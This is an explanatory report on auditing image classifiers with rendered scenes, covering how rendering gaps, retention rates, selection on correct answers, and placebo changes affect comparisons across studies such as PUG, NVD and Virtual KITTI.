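### Zoom, rotation and a mug of coffee

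For the orange, Leclerc and colleagues crossed background with zoom. The classifier was generally very accurate when the orange was twice its usual size, but it failed in one sunny mountain scene at that size. An auditor who tested zoom only in a plain scene would have missed this failure. As with the cow and the camel, crossing cancels the rendering gap except for any part specific to one pairing of zoom and scene. For example, low sun might bring out coarse detail on the orange's skin that is visible only in close-up.

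Turning a drill changed its score a great deal, while turning a tennis ball or a baseball made little difference. The balls are a natural comparison group, because if something in the rendering setup lowered accuracy whenever an object turned, their scores should have dropped too. But this comparison can't rule out artifacts that depend on an object's shape, such as a badly drawn edge that is visible only when the drill faces the camera. The baseball also scored 100 percent on clean renders, so it may have been too easy to show a moderate loss.

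In the last of these experiments, Leclerc and colleagues investigated why ResNet-18 did worse on the mug when its inside was visible. They suspected that the classifier relied on the presence of coffee, because mugs in ImageNet photographs usually contain some. They filled the rendered mug with mixtures of water, milk and coffee and used only viewpoints that showed the inside. The classifier was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee. Water shifted its predictions towards "bucket", and milk towards "cup" or "pill bottle". Its prediction was the same for every liquid at only 20.7 percent of viewpoints.

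This comparison is well controlled, since the mug, the room and the camera stay the same. But a constant rendering gap doesn't cancel out of the share of viewpoints with an unchanged answer, because that share isn't a difference in accuracy. ResNet-18 recognised the mug in only 13.4 percent of clean renders, so it was probably unsure of its answer before any liquid was added, and an unsure classifier changes its answer easily. The software may also render black coffee more realistically than clear water. The direction of the changes is better evidence than their frequency, because uncertainty alone wouldn't shift the answers towards "coffee mug" when the mug holds coffee.

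(The researchers also swapped the objects' surface textures, a test that scores only images the classifier had first got right.)

### One factor at a time from a plain scene

PUG: ImageNet, the *PUG* data set used in the earlier comparison of ResNet50 and Swin, has 88,328 renders of 724 objects. The researchers changed one factor at a time, mostly on a salt flat, their plainest background. This table gives the lowest and highest scores among the eleven models in the main results.

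| Factor | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Camera yaw | 31.7 | 56.0 |
| Camera pitch | 23.4 | 45.6 |
| Camera roll | 17.6 | 41.8 |
| Object yaw | 30.8 | 56.9 |
| Object pitch | 17.6 | 35.3 |
| Object roll | 15.4 | 34.2 |
| Object size | 30.5 | 52.9 |
| Texture | 23.4 | 42.9 |
| Background | 20.5 | 42.0 |
| Light | 3.3 | 19.1 |

Each score averages over all the values of a factor, so the table contains no within-render contrasts. An auditor can still calculate these contrasts by running a model on the images, because the data set records the factor values behind every image.

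The lighting scores are the hardest to use. *PUG* describes the seven factor values as intensities, but they are colours: white, red, green, blue, cyan, magenta and yellow. The researchers varied them in an opera house, so comparing the lighting scores with those from the salt flat changes both the light and the place. The low scores also limit how large a drop the experiment could show. One version of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, averaged 3.3 percent. If each colour has the same number of images, the model's seven scores add up to 23.1, so it scored at most 23.1 percent under white light and could lose no more than that under another colour. BLIP, a similar model that appears only in the appendix, scored below 1 percent on every factor, so its scores had very little room to fall.

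*PUG* also argues that its low scores come from the factors, not the graphics. ResNet101, a larger relative of ResNet-18, recognised at least one image in every category except submarines, shirts and loupes. The researchers assume that if a model recognises a category's objects once, its failures at other factor values are probably due to those values. This is a weak test, since locomotives pass it with a score of 0.31 percent, or about one image in 320. A single success shows that the graphics don't make locomotives unrecognisable in every scene, but the rendering gap could still be much larger in some scenes than in others.

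From the same data, the researchers reported no statistically significant relationship between a model's ImageNet accuracy and its accuracy on any factor. Yet the highest correlation was 0.61, for camera roll, which suggests that they had too few models to detect a relationship.

### Rendering every combination

The crossed animals would support contrasts like the one between cows and camels, but *PUG* mostly uses them for other purposes. In one experiment, a ResNet50 trained on renders with 50 of the backgrounds got 80 percent right on the other 14, but it did considerably worse on unseen backgrounds when trained on only 30. These results measure how well a model generalises from renders to other renders, so they are weak evidence about a model trained on photographs.

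A second experiment comes closer to a difference-in-differences. It used nine ready-made models that relate images to text and represent each image as a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. The researchers subtracted the embedding of an image of a penguin in a village square from that of the penguin in a restaurant, did the same for other animals, and measured how closely the directions of the resulting changes matched. A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The average was 0.78 for changes of background, 0.15 for texture and 0.06 for size.

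Subtracting one of an animal's embeddings from the other removes anything that rendering adds equally to both. The 0.78 therefore suggests that a new background shifts different animals in broadly the same way. The animals may still lose different amounts of accuracy, because the same shift may push one over the boundary to a wrong answer and leave another on the right side.

Gutbier (2025), in *Design and Implementation of an Unreal Engine 5 Plugin*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Bamberg, used a crossed design to test classifiers trained on photographs. The design crosses 28 3D objects, four in each of seven categories, with eight backgrounds, six surface materials, four light colours, eight camera positions, and fog on or off, giving 86,016 images. The best of eight classifiers, ConvNeXt-Large, got 37.5 percent right overall. Its rounded averages for each factor were as follows.

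| Factor | Best value | Worst value | Points between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | Front, 61 | Right side, 27 | 34 |
| Material | Original, 49 | Checkerboard, 25 | 24 |
| Background | Sahara, 42 | Slate quarry, 32 | 10 |
| Light colour | White, 40 | Blue, 35 | 5 |
| Fog | On, 40 | Off, 36 | 4 |

Each of these averages covers every combination of the other factors, so the front-to-side contrast of 34 points doesn't depend on one particular background or lamp, as it would in a design that changes one factor at a time.

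Gutbier also reports a score of 70.5 percent on the 224 plainest images, which show the front view, the original material, white light and no fog on all eight backgrounds. He says the fall from there to the overall 37.5 percent is partly due to the changes compounding one another. The averages allow a rough check. Relative to the overall score, the front view adds 23.5 points, the original material adds 11.5, white light adds 2.5, and the absence of fog subtracts 1.5. If these effects simply add up, the plain images should score 73.5 percent, or about 72 if the sum is done in log-odds. Both are within sampling error of 70.5, so compounding isn't needed to explain the fall. This checks only one combination of view, material, light and fog, and interactions in opposite directions could cancel there.

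All eight classifiers did better with fog, which is odd because fog hides things. Gutbier suggests that it conceals background clutter, which would fit the classifiers' success with the mug against open skies. If so, fog should help more in the quarry than in the Sahara, and the crossed images could test this with a second difference. The thesis gives averages for each factor value but doesn't make that comparison. Fog could also be covering up rendering artifacts in the background. In that case, the rendering gap is smaller with fog than without it, and fog might not help at all on photographs.

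Even a complete crossing can be limited by the objects it includes and the way its images are rendered. Gutbier left out some objects, such as oranges, because they became unrecognisable under new materials or lights. That is sensible if a person couldn't recognise them either, but the material contrast then describes only objects that remain recognisable when their material changes. The Unreal Engine needs several frames to update indirect light after a colour change, so the plugin waits a fixed twentieth of a second before taking each picture. If that were too short for a complex scene, some of the previous colour would remain in the image, and the artifact would depend on the order in which the images were rendered.

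### Sampling when there are too many combinations

Crossing becomes impractical as the number of factors grows. In *MAPS*, Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,618 objects from 560 ImageNet categories and varied nine factors: the background's hue and saturation, the camera's distance, roll and two angles, and the lamp's brightness and two angles. Crossing just three values of each factor would require 19,683 images per object. They instead rendered 5,000 images of each object in 100 of the categories, using *Latin hypercube sampling*, which divides each factor's range into 5,000 equal slices, samples each slice once, and combines the factors' values at random.

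For each object and each of 20 classifiers, they then fitted a regression that predicts the *margin*, the model's score for the right category minus its highest score for a wrong one. A positive margin means a correct answer. A second regression added squared terms and the products of pairs of factors. The products capture interactions between two factors, such as a zoom level that matters more against one background than another, but not failures that require three factors at once.

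A rendering penalty that lowers all of an object's margins equally changes only the constant term of the regression, so it doesn't affect the factors' coefficients. Margins also have no floor at zero. Galella and colleagues rescaled the margins for each model and object to have the same spread, which also cancels a penalty that shrinks all margins in proportion. A plain subtraction would not cancel such a penalty. But because of the rescaling, the coefficients show only how important each factor is relative to the others, so a model whose margins barely change can have the same profile as one whose margins change a lot.

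Camera distance and elevation were among the three strongest factors for every classifier, and lighting mattered less. Extreme elevations, high or low, did disproportionate harm. The researchers suggest that ImageNet contains too few photographs from such distances and angles. The range of distances tested must also contribute. The camera moved between 1 and 8 units from the object, so in an image only 224 pixels across, the object appeared roughly an eighth as wide at the farthest distance as at the nearest. A narrower range would probably have made distance look less important.

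The profiles are more useful for comparing models. ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet, another older classifier, have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (69.76 and 69.78 percent), but they differ markedly in their sensitivity to background saturation and the lamp's brightness. Galella and colleagues intend the data set for such comparisons, not for measuring absolute robustness in deployment.

The finding that lighting matters little is compatible with the very low lighting scores in *PUG*, because *PUG* changed the colour of the light, while Galella and colleagues changed its direction and brightness. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a simulated test of models that control robots, treats colour, direction, shiny highlights and shadows as four separate factors. Gutbier's coloured lights lowered ConvNeXt-Large's score by at most 5 points, so the opera house or the strength of its lamps may account for much of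 the poor performance in *PUG*.

### Models that answer in words

With a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, the auditor also has to keep the question the same. *PUG* includes a set called PUG: SPAR in which such models choose the right caption for a picture of an animal. The best model scored 78 percent across ten backgrounds and 94 percent on the salt flat alone. Because the captions for the ten backgrounds named the place as well as the animal, the model had 320 to choose from, compared with 32 on the salt flat. The researchers conclude that the models are not robust to changes of background, but some of the 16-point difference must come from the number of captions.

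Comparing textures within the salt flat avoids this problem, because the background and the captions stay the same. All ten models did 15 to 30 points worse when the animals had a grass or stone texture. Those results date from 2023, and the models are now several generations old.

Yee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SynDORBench*, asked 17 vision-language models whether a person was visible in a rendered outdoor scene. They balanced the images separately for each factor, including distance, light and viewpoint, without rendering every combination. The seven open models with six to eight billion parameters averaged 84.7 percent with the camera 5.4 metres away and 71.8 percent at 23 metres, a drop of 12.9 points within the rendered images. The researchers chose small models for speed, and the one commercial model, GPT-4o-mini, dates from July 2024, so the scores don't show how the strongest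 current systems would perform.

The right answer can also change with distance. Yee and colleagues labelled the night scenes by whether a human viewer could make out the figure, so moving the camera back can turn a "yes" into a "no". A model that always answered "yes" would then lose accuracy without behaving any differently. One sign of this is that macro-F1, a measure that gives the rarer answer the same weight as the common one, rose from 57.2 to 59.6 for the same seven models as the camera moved back, although the paper reports that it fell consistently. The smallest model's accuracy also more than doubled, from 10.0 to 22.7 percent, probably not because it saw people better from further away.

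Differences between models are easier to interpret, because every model is tested on the same images and labels. Between the nearest and the furthest camera, Phi-4-multimodal's accuracy fell from 85.0 to 79.5 percent, and LLaVA-NeXT-Video's from 82.0 to 54.9. The second difference, between these two drops, is about 22 points. The two models started only 3 points apart, so LLaVA-NeXT-Video's drop is also far larger as a share of its initial accuracy or in odds.

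## Counting only the scenes a model first gets right

Comparing the drops in two models' accuracy is harder when one of them handles renders much better from the start. If model A gets 90 percent of the reference scenes right and model B gets 60, model A has more correct answers to lose, and some of the 30-point gap may come from the graphics. In *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022) proposed a method, Counterfactual Simulation Testing, to remove the rendering gap from such comparisons. For each model, they keep only the rendered scenes that it classifies correctly at the reference condition, then change one factor and count how many of those scenes it still gets right. They don't describe the method as difference-in-differences, but comparing two models this way is a kind of second difference, measured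 in shares of the scenes each model first got right instead of percentage points.

### One kitchen and 92 objects

Ruiz and colleagues asked whether convolutional networks or transformers cope better when a scene changes. Convolutional networks combine neighbouring pixels first and distant parts of the image later, while transformers can relate distant parts early. Previous comparisons had often used new transformers and convolutional networks with older designs and training recipes, so the results could reflect those older methods as much as the type of architecture. The researchers instead compared Swin, a transformer, with ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network. The models form five pairs, and the two models in each pair have nearly the same size and ImageNet accuracy.

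The test images are the 272,000 renders in the Naturalistic Variation Object Dataset (NVD), made with ThreeDWorld, a simulator developed at MIT. Each shows one of 92 objects, from 17 ImageNet categories, on a table in the same kitchen. The scenes use 27 lighting environments, from dark to overexposed, and vary in five other ways. The object turns through a full circle in steps of 15 degrees, or the camera circles it in steps of 30. The camera rises from level to directly overhead in steps of 5 degrees. The object shrinks to a fifth of its full size. A stone bookend, a red die or a green L-shaped block slides across in front of it. With 92 objects under 27 lightings, each factor value has 2,484 scenes.

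The table gives each network's accuracy on ImageNet photographs, counting only its top guess, and its average accuracy over all of NVD, where the correct category can be any of its top five guesses. The networks marked "22k" trained first on a larger version of ImageNet.

| Pair | ConvNeXt, photographs | Swin, photographs | ConvNeXt, NVD | Swin, NVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 82.1 | 81.2 | 46.7 | 41.1 |
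| Small | 83.1 | 83.2 | 50.0 | 42.9 |
| Base | 83.8 | 83.5 | 50.2 | 45.2 |
| Base, 22k | 85.8 | 85.2 | 58.9 | 56.6 |
| Large, 22k | 86.6 | 86.3 | 67.6 | 61.4 |

ConvNeXt scores higher on NVD in every pair, including the one where Swin is slightly ahead on photographs. Ruiz and colleagues conclude that ConvNeXt generalises better to renders. The averages alone can't establish this, because they include all the awkward angles, sizes and obstructions. A network that loses less accuracy on top views would also have a higher average, even if its rendering gap were no smaller.

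The researchers reject raw accuracy as a measure of robustness because of the same ambiguity. All ten networks were trained on photographs, which may have prepared some of them better than others for rendered images.

### The retention rate

Ruiz and colleagues call their alternative the proportion of correct conserved predictions. This report calls it the *retention rate*. It is the share of scenes classified correctly at the reference condition that the model still classifies correctly at another factor value. They recommend an easy reference condition, so that few scenes drop out. For size, the reference is the full-size object, which the large Swin recognises in 90.5 percent of scenes and the large ConvNeXt in 93.8 percent. For elevation, the reference is a camera 45 degrees above the object.

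These figures are again based on the network's five best guesses. The objects stand on a dining table, which is itself an ImageNet category, so a network that recognises the hammer may still rank the table first. Ruiz and colleagues repeated the experiments using only the top guess and considered the results too noisy to interpret.

A model's retention rate excludes any object that the model never recognises because of a defect in the object's render. This is how the rate cancels a proportional gap.

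### Results for viewpoint, size and occlusion

Every network did much worse away from the reference condition. With the camera directly overhead, the large ConvNeXt did best, retaining around 73 percent of the scenes it had recognised from 45 degrees. Retention also fell sharply when the camera was level with the object. Each ConvNeXt retained more from above than its Swin counterpart. At low elevations, the small ConvNeXt did very badly, and both base-sized ConvNeXts were slightly behind Swin over part of the range.

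When the objects shrank, ConvNeXt stayed correct far more often than Swin in three of the five pairs: small, base 22k and large 22k. In the other two, the networks were about level, with Swin slightly ahead on the smallest objects. Larger networks and those with more training data generally held up better on every factor.

Swin did better when something blocked the view. Retention fell steeply for all the networks as the obstruction slid towards the middle, and with the object directly behind it, every Swin retained more than its ConvNeXt counterpart. Ruiz and colleagues also have evidence from photographs here. They removed random patches from ordinary ImageNet images and found Swin slightly ahead when less than half of the image was missing, and far ahead beyond that. There is no rendering gap in that experiment, so the agreement is decent evidence, although a missing patch isn't quite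 the same as a die in the way. (The supplement confuses matters. It describes a newer version, Swin V2, as performing almost identically to Swin under occlusion, but also as less robust to occlusion than ConvNeXt. The second statement may be a slip.)

### Turning the object under fixed light

When the camera circles an object, the light on the visible side changes along with the view. Many of the lighting environments in NVD have light shining through a window behind the object, so the object is backlit from the usual camera position. From the opposite side, the camera captures the object's back, which is often overexposed. The networks did worst from this side, and the drop could come from the unfamiliar view or from the overexposure.

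In the object-rotation images, the object turns while the camera and lights stay fixed, so the back of the microwave comes into view without the window moving behind the camera. ConvNeXt retained more than Swin on average in both experiments, but its lead was smaller when the object turned. Ruiz and colleagues infer that ConvNeXt also copes better with changes in lighting, which would account for its larger lead when the camera moved.

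This inference subtracts one second difference from another. The effect of seeing the back of a microwave should roughly cancel for each network, because both experiments show it. The effect of lighting remains, but so does the effect of the background, because a circling camera sees a different part of the kitchen behind the object at every step. ConvNeXt's extra lead could therefore come from coping better with background clutter. Ruiz and colleagues describe the separation as partial. An auditor could isolate the effect of lighting further by rotating only the lights while the object and camera stay still.

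### Losses without gains

The retention rate accounts for scenes that a model gets right at first and wrong after the factor changes, but not for scenes that go from wrong to right. Suppose a model classifies 100 scenes, each from the front and from the top, with these results.

| | Right from the top | Wrong from the top |
|---|---|---|
| Right from the front | 49 | 21 |
| Wrong from the front | 21 | 9 |

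The model gets 70 scenes right from each view, so the within-render contrast is zero. Of the 70 it gets right from the first view, it also gets 49 right from the second, a retention rate of 70 percent. An auditor who read this as a 30 percent loss of accuracy would report a serious weakness in a model that does equally well from both views.

Let A₀ and A₁ be the model's accuracy at the reference condition and at the other factor value, and let L and G be the scenes lost and gained as shares of all scenes. Then

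A₀ − A₁ = L − G

retention rate = (A₀ − L) ÷ A₀ = A₁ ÷ A₀ − G ÷ A₀

So the retention rate cannot exceed the share of accuracy the model keeps, and the two are equal only if there are no gains.

In NVD, some of ConvNeXt's wrong answers became right once the die, the bookend or the block came into view, which Ruiz and colleagues attribute to a heavier reliance on nearby context. Their supplement includes a second measure, the proportion of all conserved predictions, which also counts scenes the network first got wrong. Swin's advantage under occlusion was even larger on this measure, because ConvNeXt's answers changed more in both directions. Ruiz and colleagues also mention the share of wrong predictions that become correct as a possible measure, but do not plot it.

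The missing gains can't matter much for the large networks. Only scenes that a network gets wrong at the reference condition can become gains, and the large ConvNeXt gets just 6.2 percent wrong at full size. If it does equally well from 45 degrees, a retention rate of 73 percent from the top puts its accuracy there between 68.5 percent, with no gains, and 74.7 percent, if it gains every scene it could. That is a large drop in either case, of 19 to 25 points. Ruiz and colleagues don't state such baselines for the smaller networks, which probably had more room for gains.

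Large offsetting changes also occur outside rendered scenes. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put long strings of meaningless made-up words in front of exam questions for language models. GPT-4.1 averaged 78 percent on one set of questions both with and without them. But after a correction for sampling noise, its accuracy fell by almost 20 points on the tenth of questions where the nonsense did most harm, and gains on other questions offset this loss. The affected questions varied between models, with an average correlation of zero.

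### How much of the rendering gap remains

The retention rate doesn't cancel a constant shift in log-odds. In the earlier example of such a shift, the model kept 67 percent of its frontal accuracy on real images and only 29 percent on renders. If there are no gains, these are also its retention rates, so the gap between real images and renders remains.

This can distort a comparison even between two models with high baselines. Suppose that shrinking an object divides the odds of a right answer by the same factor for the large ConvNeXt and the large Swin, and that ConvNeXt, starting from 93.8 percent accuracy, retains 70 percent of the scenes it first got right. Swin, starting from 90.5 percent, would retain 60 percent, again assuming no gains. Both networks drop by the same amount in log-odds, so the 10-point difference in retention comes entirely from the 3.3-point difference in starting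 accuracy. If ConvNeXt starts ahead because it handles graphics better, the comparison still contains part of the rendering gap that the method was supposed to remove.

The measure also makes models hard to compare, because each is scored on its own set of scenes. Suppose there are 50 easy objects and 50 hard ones. Model A recognises all 100 from the front, and 45 of the easy ones and 25 of the hard ones from the top. Model B recognises only the 50 easy ones from the front, and 45 of those from the top. B's retention rate is 90 percent and A's is 70 percent, although A recognises 70 objects from the top and B only 45. B scores higher because the hard objects it missed from the front are left out of its score.

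High baselines help here because they force the two sets to overlap. The large networks recognise 90.5 and 93.8 percent of the full-size objects, so at least 84.3 percent of the scenes must be in both sets, or about nine tenths of each. The smaller networks' sets may have overlapped less.

Researchers also filter objects by success before they calculate anything. Ruiz and colleagues left out iPods and paintbrushes because all the networks did very badly on them. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) started with 46,207 3D objects and kept 14,789, leaving out those with fewer than 10 percent of renders classified correctly or with no clear favourite among the predicted categories. A rule based on many renders of each object depends less on chance than one based on a single image, but the results still apply only to objects that are reasonably easy for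 models to classify.

### Luck at the reference condition

A classifier can get a borderline scene right by luck, even though it always gives the same answer for the same image. An irrelevant detail, such as the exact angle of a handle, can decide whether the answer is right, and these details change whenever the camera moves.

Suppose model A always recognises 80 of 100 scenes and has an even chance on each new image of the other 20. Model B always recognises 40 and has an even chance on the other 60. On average, A gets 90 right and B gets 70. Now the auditor moves the camera in a way that makes the scenes no harder for either model. A keeps the 80 scenes it always recognises and half of the 10 it got right by luck, so it retains 85 of 90, or 94 percent. B keeps its 40 and half of the 30 it got right by luck, so it retains 55 of 70, or 79 percent. The auditor would conclude that A is more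 robust, even though moving the camera harmed neither model.

Language models show the same pattern. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) measures how often models change their answers to multiple-choice questions when the options appear in a different order, which shouldn't matter. Less accurate models changed their answers more often, with a rank correlation of −0.88, even among results where accuracy was too low to limit how often answers could change.

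This is mean reversion again, more often called regression to the mean, and it also affects difference-in-differences studies. Researchers often match their two groups on the outcome before the policy began, to make them more alike. Daw and Hatfield (2018) found that this can create bias. Garrido, a health services researcher, explains their finding in a blog post, using a hypothetical counselling programme for bereaved spouses, who rate their satisfaction with the hospital. Spouses in the programme start out less satisfied than those at other hospitals. To match the groups, the researcher keeps unusually satisfied people from the programme and unusually dissatisfied people from the other hospitals. Over time, both sets drift back towards their own group's average, so satisfaction falls in the programme group and rises in the comparison group, making the counselling appear harmful even if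 it has no effect.

The retention rate is an extreme form of this matching, because both models start with a score of 100 percent on the scenes that remain. Ham and Miratrix (2022) observe in *Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis* that matching on earlier outcomes undermines the second difference by forcing the groups to start out equal. Comparing two retention rates therefore only compares the models' scores at the new factor value, each on the scenes it first got right, with no difference at the reference condition to subtract.

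According to Garrido, the health economist Andrew Ryan pointed to results in which matching on earlier outcomes reduced bias. Daw and Hatfield replied, after further simulations, that whether matching helps depends on how people come to be in each group. It can help when both groups come from one population and the programme picks people because of their earlier results, but it can do harm when the groups come from different populations, as two different networks presumably do.

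Ham and Miratrix treat matching on an earlier outcome as a trade-off when parallel trends doesn't hold without it. Matching makes the groups more alike in hidden ways, and it works better the more reliably the earlier outcome reflects lasting differences. They reanalysed a study of how a principal's departure affects a school's maths scores and concluded that matching had probably made the estimate more credible. For renders, the equivalent of reliability is how well one right answer predicts that the model will recognise the same scene in a slightly different image. This is probably high for a large network shown a full-size banana and low for a tiny network shown a spatula in the dark.

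ImageNet-v2, a well-known set of photographs collected to resemble ImageNet, shows how large the effect can be. Models score 11 to 14 points lower on it than on ImageNet. Its creators matched the two sets on how often human annotators accepted an image's label, using few annotators per image. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compares this to flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping those that always land heads. The chosen coins look rigged until they are flipped again. When the researchers asked 40 annotators about each image, the acceptance rate was 85.2 percent for ImageNet and 80.7 percent for ImageNet-v2. After they corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

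Luck also enters through the choice of reference condition. For pose, Ruiz and colleagues suggest using the pose with the highest accuracy. Suppose all 24 rotations of an object are equally easy, and each measured score has an independent standard error of 2 points. The best of the 24 scores will be about 4 points too high on average, so every other rotation will look about 4 points harder than it is. Leaderboards have the same problem, and *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) puts the inflation of the top score at around 1 point on several versions of SWE-bench, a test of programming ability. Fixing one reference condition for all the models in advance, such as a camera elevation of 45 degrees, avoids the problem. So does choosing the best rotation on half of the objects and measuring drops on the rest.

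### Lemons in zebra skin

When Leclerc and colleagues swapped the surface textures of objects, they also scored only images that ResNet-18 had classified correctly with the original texture. They covered eight objects, including household items and fruit, with the skins of seven animals, including a zebra, a crocodile and an elephant, and rendered the 56 combinations in many poses. The new skins reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on the selected images by 90 to 95 percent.

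Luck can't explain a loss of this size. If the skins made no difference, the retention rate should be at least as high as the classifier's ordinary accuracy, because the classifier is, if anything, more likely to get a scene right if it has done so before. An ordinary accuracy below 10 percent is conceivable for the mug, which the classifier seldom recognised even in clean renders, but not for the lemon, which it always recognised in them. The wrong answers also matched the textures more than the shapes. The main exception was the pitcher, which the classifier most often called a vase. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that vases in the training photographs have such varied textures that the classifier had to learn their shape.

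The experiment doesn't include a harmless swap, such as giving the lemon a slightly different yellow peel. Wrapping any new image around a 3D object can stretch the image or leave visible seams, and some of the loss may come from these flaws.

### Gains, common scenes and placebo changes

The simplest remedy is to report gains alongside losses. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which deals with replacing an old model with a new one, calls a change from right to wrong a negative flip and the reverse a positive flip. It measures negative flips as a share of all images. If an auditor measures both kinds this way, the negative flip rate minus the positive flip rate is the drop in accuracy. *Are You Sure?* (2023), which studies language models whose first answers are challenged, reports the change in accuracy along with separate rates at which right and wrong answers change.

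With both counts, an auditor can test whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain. *Maya a1* (2026), a study of whether the order of options affects a model's answers, uses McNemar's test for this kind of paired result. The test uses only the scenes where the two results differ and assumes that each is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The 21 losses and 21 gains in the earlier example are no evidence of a drop. Under that assumption, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 would occur about 0.8 percent of the time. For NVD, the auditor would have to adjust the test, because 27 scenes of the same hammer under different lightings are not independent.

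Comparisons between models should also use the same scenes for each model. Scoring every model on every scene is usually better than keeping only the scenes that every model gets right at the reference condition. The restricted set would prevent model B from benefiting from its failure on the hard objects, but it would still include scenes a model got right by luck, and a single weak model could eliminate most of the interesting scenes.

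Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, reach the same conclusion about language models. They changed a number partway through an arithmetic problem and checked whether the model's answer changed as it should. Counting only the problems that the model had originally solved raised the score for all four models that made mistakes, by 1.6 to 7.4 points, although two of the four increases could be due to chance. They prove an identity for the size of the increase which, applied to renders, becomes

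retention rate = A₁ + Cov(right at reference, right at new value) ÷ A₀

The covariance is high when a model gets the same scenes right each time. Two models with equal accuracy at both factor values can therefore have different retention rates because one is more consistent about which scenes it gets right. Pan and Pan advise filtering only when the remaining items can't be scored. An auditor who built the scenes knows all the right answers, so they never need to filter.

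Consistency may still be worth measuring, since a car that recognises a pedestrian from one angle should also recognise them from the next. To measure it, the auditor needs a *placebo change*, one that should make no difference, such as moving the camera by half a degree. Economists run a similar test when they estimate a policy's effect on a date when nothing happened. The retention rate after a placebo change shows how many scenes a model loses by chance alone. NVD already includes a near-placebo, since its 50-degree elevation is so close to the 45-degree reference that most losses there are probably due to chance.

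The placebo image can also serve as a fresh baseline. The auditor selects scenes using the original reference image, then compares accuracy on the placebo image with accuracy at the new factor value. In the example with secure and even-chance scenes, model A gets 85 of its 90 selected scenes right both on the placebo image and after the camera movement, and model B gets 55 of its 70 right both times. Neither shows a drop, which is correct because the movement is harmless. Zhang and colleagues similarly estimated how much answers vary when nothing changes and subtracted that amount. In a separate check, they used some answers to find the worst-affected questions and others to measure the damage.

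A placebo change must leave both the scene and the rendering artifacts unchanged. Moving the camera half a degree does this, so it can measure luck but can't reveal a flat shine that appears only on top-view renders.

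## The same scenes filmed, rendered and rendered again

An auditor can detect an artifact that appears only in top-view renders by photographing the same scene from above. With real and rendered images from both viewpoints, they can measure the rendering gap at each and see whether it changes. Few studies have all four sets of images, since people usually render scenes to avoid photographing them. An easier check is to render the scene again in different software. If moving the camera overhead lowers a score by 10 points in one renderer and by 25 in the other, the gap can't be constant in both.

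### Five drives through Karlsruhe

KITTI is a standard collection of videos filmed from a car in the German city of Karlsruhe, mostly in sunshine. In *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis*, Gaidon, Wang and colleagues (2016) rebuilt five of these videos in the Unity game engine and called the result Virtual KITTI. They took the positions of the cars and the camera from laser scans and GPS, placed the trees and buildings by hand, and adjusted a virtual sun until the brightness and shadows looked right. They also made altered versions of each rebuilt video, with the camera turned 15 degrees, the sun low in the morning or evening, an overcast sky, fog, or heavy rain.

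They ran two trackers, programs that follow each car from frame to frame. Both used the same neural network to find cars in single frames but linked the detections differently. The score, MOTA (multi-object tracking accuracy), starts at 100 percent and drops for missed cars, false alarms and cars that the tracker confuses with one another.

| | DP-MCF tracker | MDP tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Real videos | 81.7 | 85.9 |
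| Rendered clones | 82.2 | 86.0 |
| *Change from the clones:* | | |
| Camera 15° right | −2.9 | −5.9 |
| Camera 15° left | −8.1 | −4.5 |
| Morning | −2.8 | −5.1 |
| Sunset | −6.8 | −6.3 |
| Overcast | −2.0 | −4.0 |
| Rain | −7.8 | −12.0 |
| Fog | −45.2 | −57.4 |

The average rendering gap was at most half a point, with the clones very slightly easier, and it did not exceed 1.5 points on any video. Gaidon and colleagues argue that because the gap is small, researchers can use virtual worlds to measure the effect of weather with all else equal.

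For each pair of videos, an automatic search chose tracker settings that gave high MOTA on both versions and a small gap between the two scores. The result shows that such settings exist, but not how large the gap would be for an auditor who tuned the tracker on real videos alone, as most developers would.

The near-zero gap in MOTA also hides larger gaps that offset each other. On the clones, MDP's recall (the share of cars it found) was 2.4 points lower than on the real videos, and its precision (the share of its detections that were correct) was 2.4 points higher. The share of cars that DP-MCF followed for at least 80 percent of their time on screen fell from 73.9 percent on the real videos to 63.9 percent on the clones. Gaidon and colleagues attribute these differences mostly to inconsistent human labelling of half-hidden cars in the real videos. If they are right, part of the measured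 gap comes from those labels, not from the graphics.

The more serious limit is that the gap could be measured only in the original conditions. KITTI has no foggy version of these five drives, so nobody knows what the trackers would score on one. The rendered fog follows a simple formula, and the rain is a particle effect that leaves out how drops on the lens bend light. A gap of half a point in sunshine is therefore almost no evidence of how large the gap would be in fog or rain.

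This matters more when the drop is small. For real fog not to harm DP-MCF, the gap would have to grow from about zero to 45 points, which is hard to believe. For an overcast sky, it would have to grow by only 2 points.

Researchers could in principle obtain the missing measurements. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) mentions a newer data set, CATS-V2V, with ten real drives at each of ten locations in varying weather and light, all tied to the same detailed map. The traffic presumably differs between drives, but researchers could clone each drive separately and compare the gaps.

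Of the two trackers, MDP lost 12 points more than DP-MCF in fog and 4 more in rain, but DP-MCF lost more at sunset and when the camera turned left. Gaidon and colleagues suggest that MDP is more overfitted to good weather because it lost more "under all conditions", but that claim is too strong even for the renders.

### The same roads in a newer engine

Four years later, Cabon, Murray and Humenberger (2020) moved the five scenes to a newer version of Unity for *Virtual KITTI 2*, improving the lighting and materials but keeping the shapes of objects and the paths of the cars the same. They then ran the DP-MCF tracker, with a newer car detector, on the altered videos from both versions of Unity. The table gives the change in MOTA from the unaltered clone, with the 2016 results for comparison.

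| Condition | Old engine, 2016 detector | Old engine, 2020 detector | New engine, 2020 detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera 15° right | −2.9 | −1.3 | −1.1 |
| Camera 30° right | not tested | −3.1 | −1.3 |
| Camera 15° left | −8.1 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| Camera 30° left | not tested | −3.2 | −2.7 |
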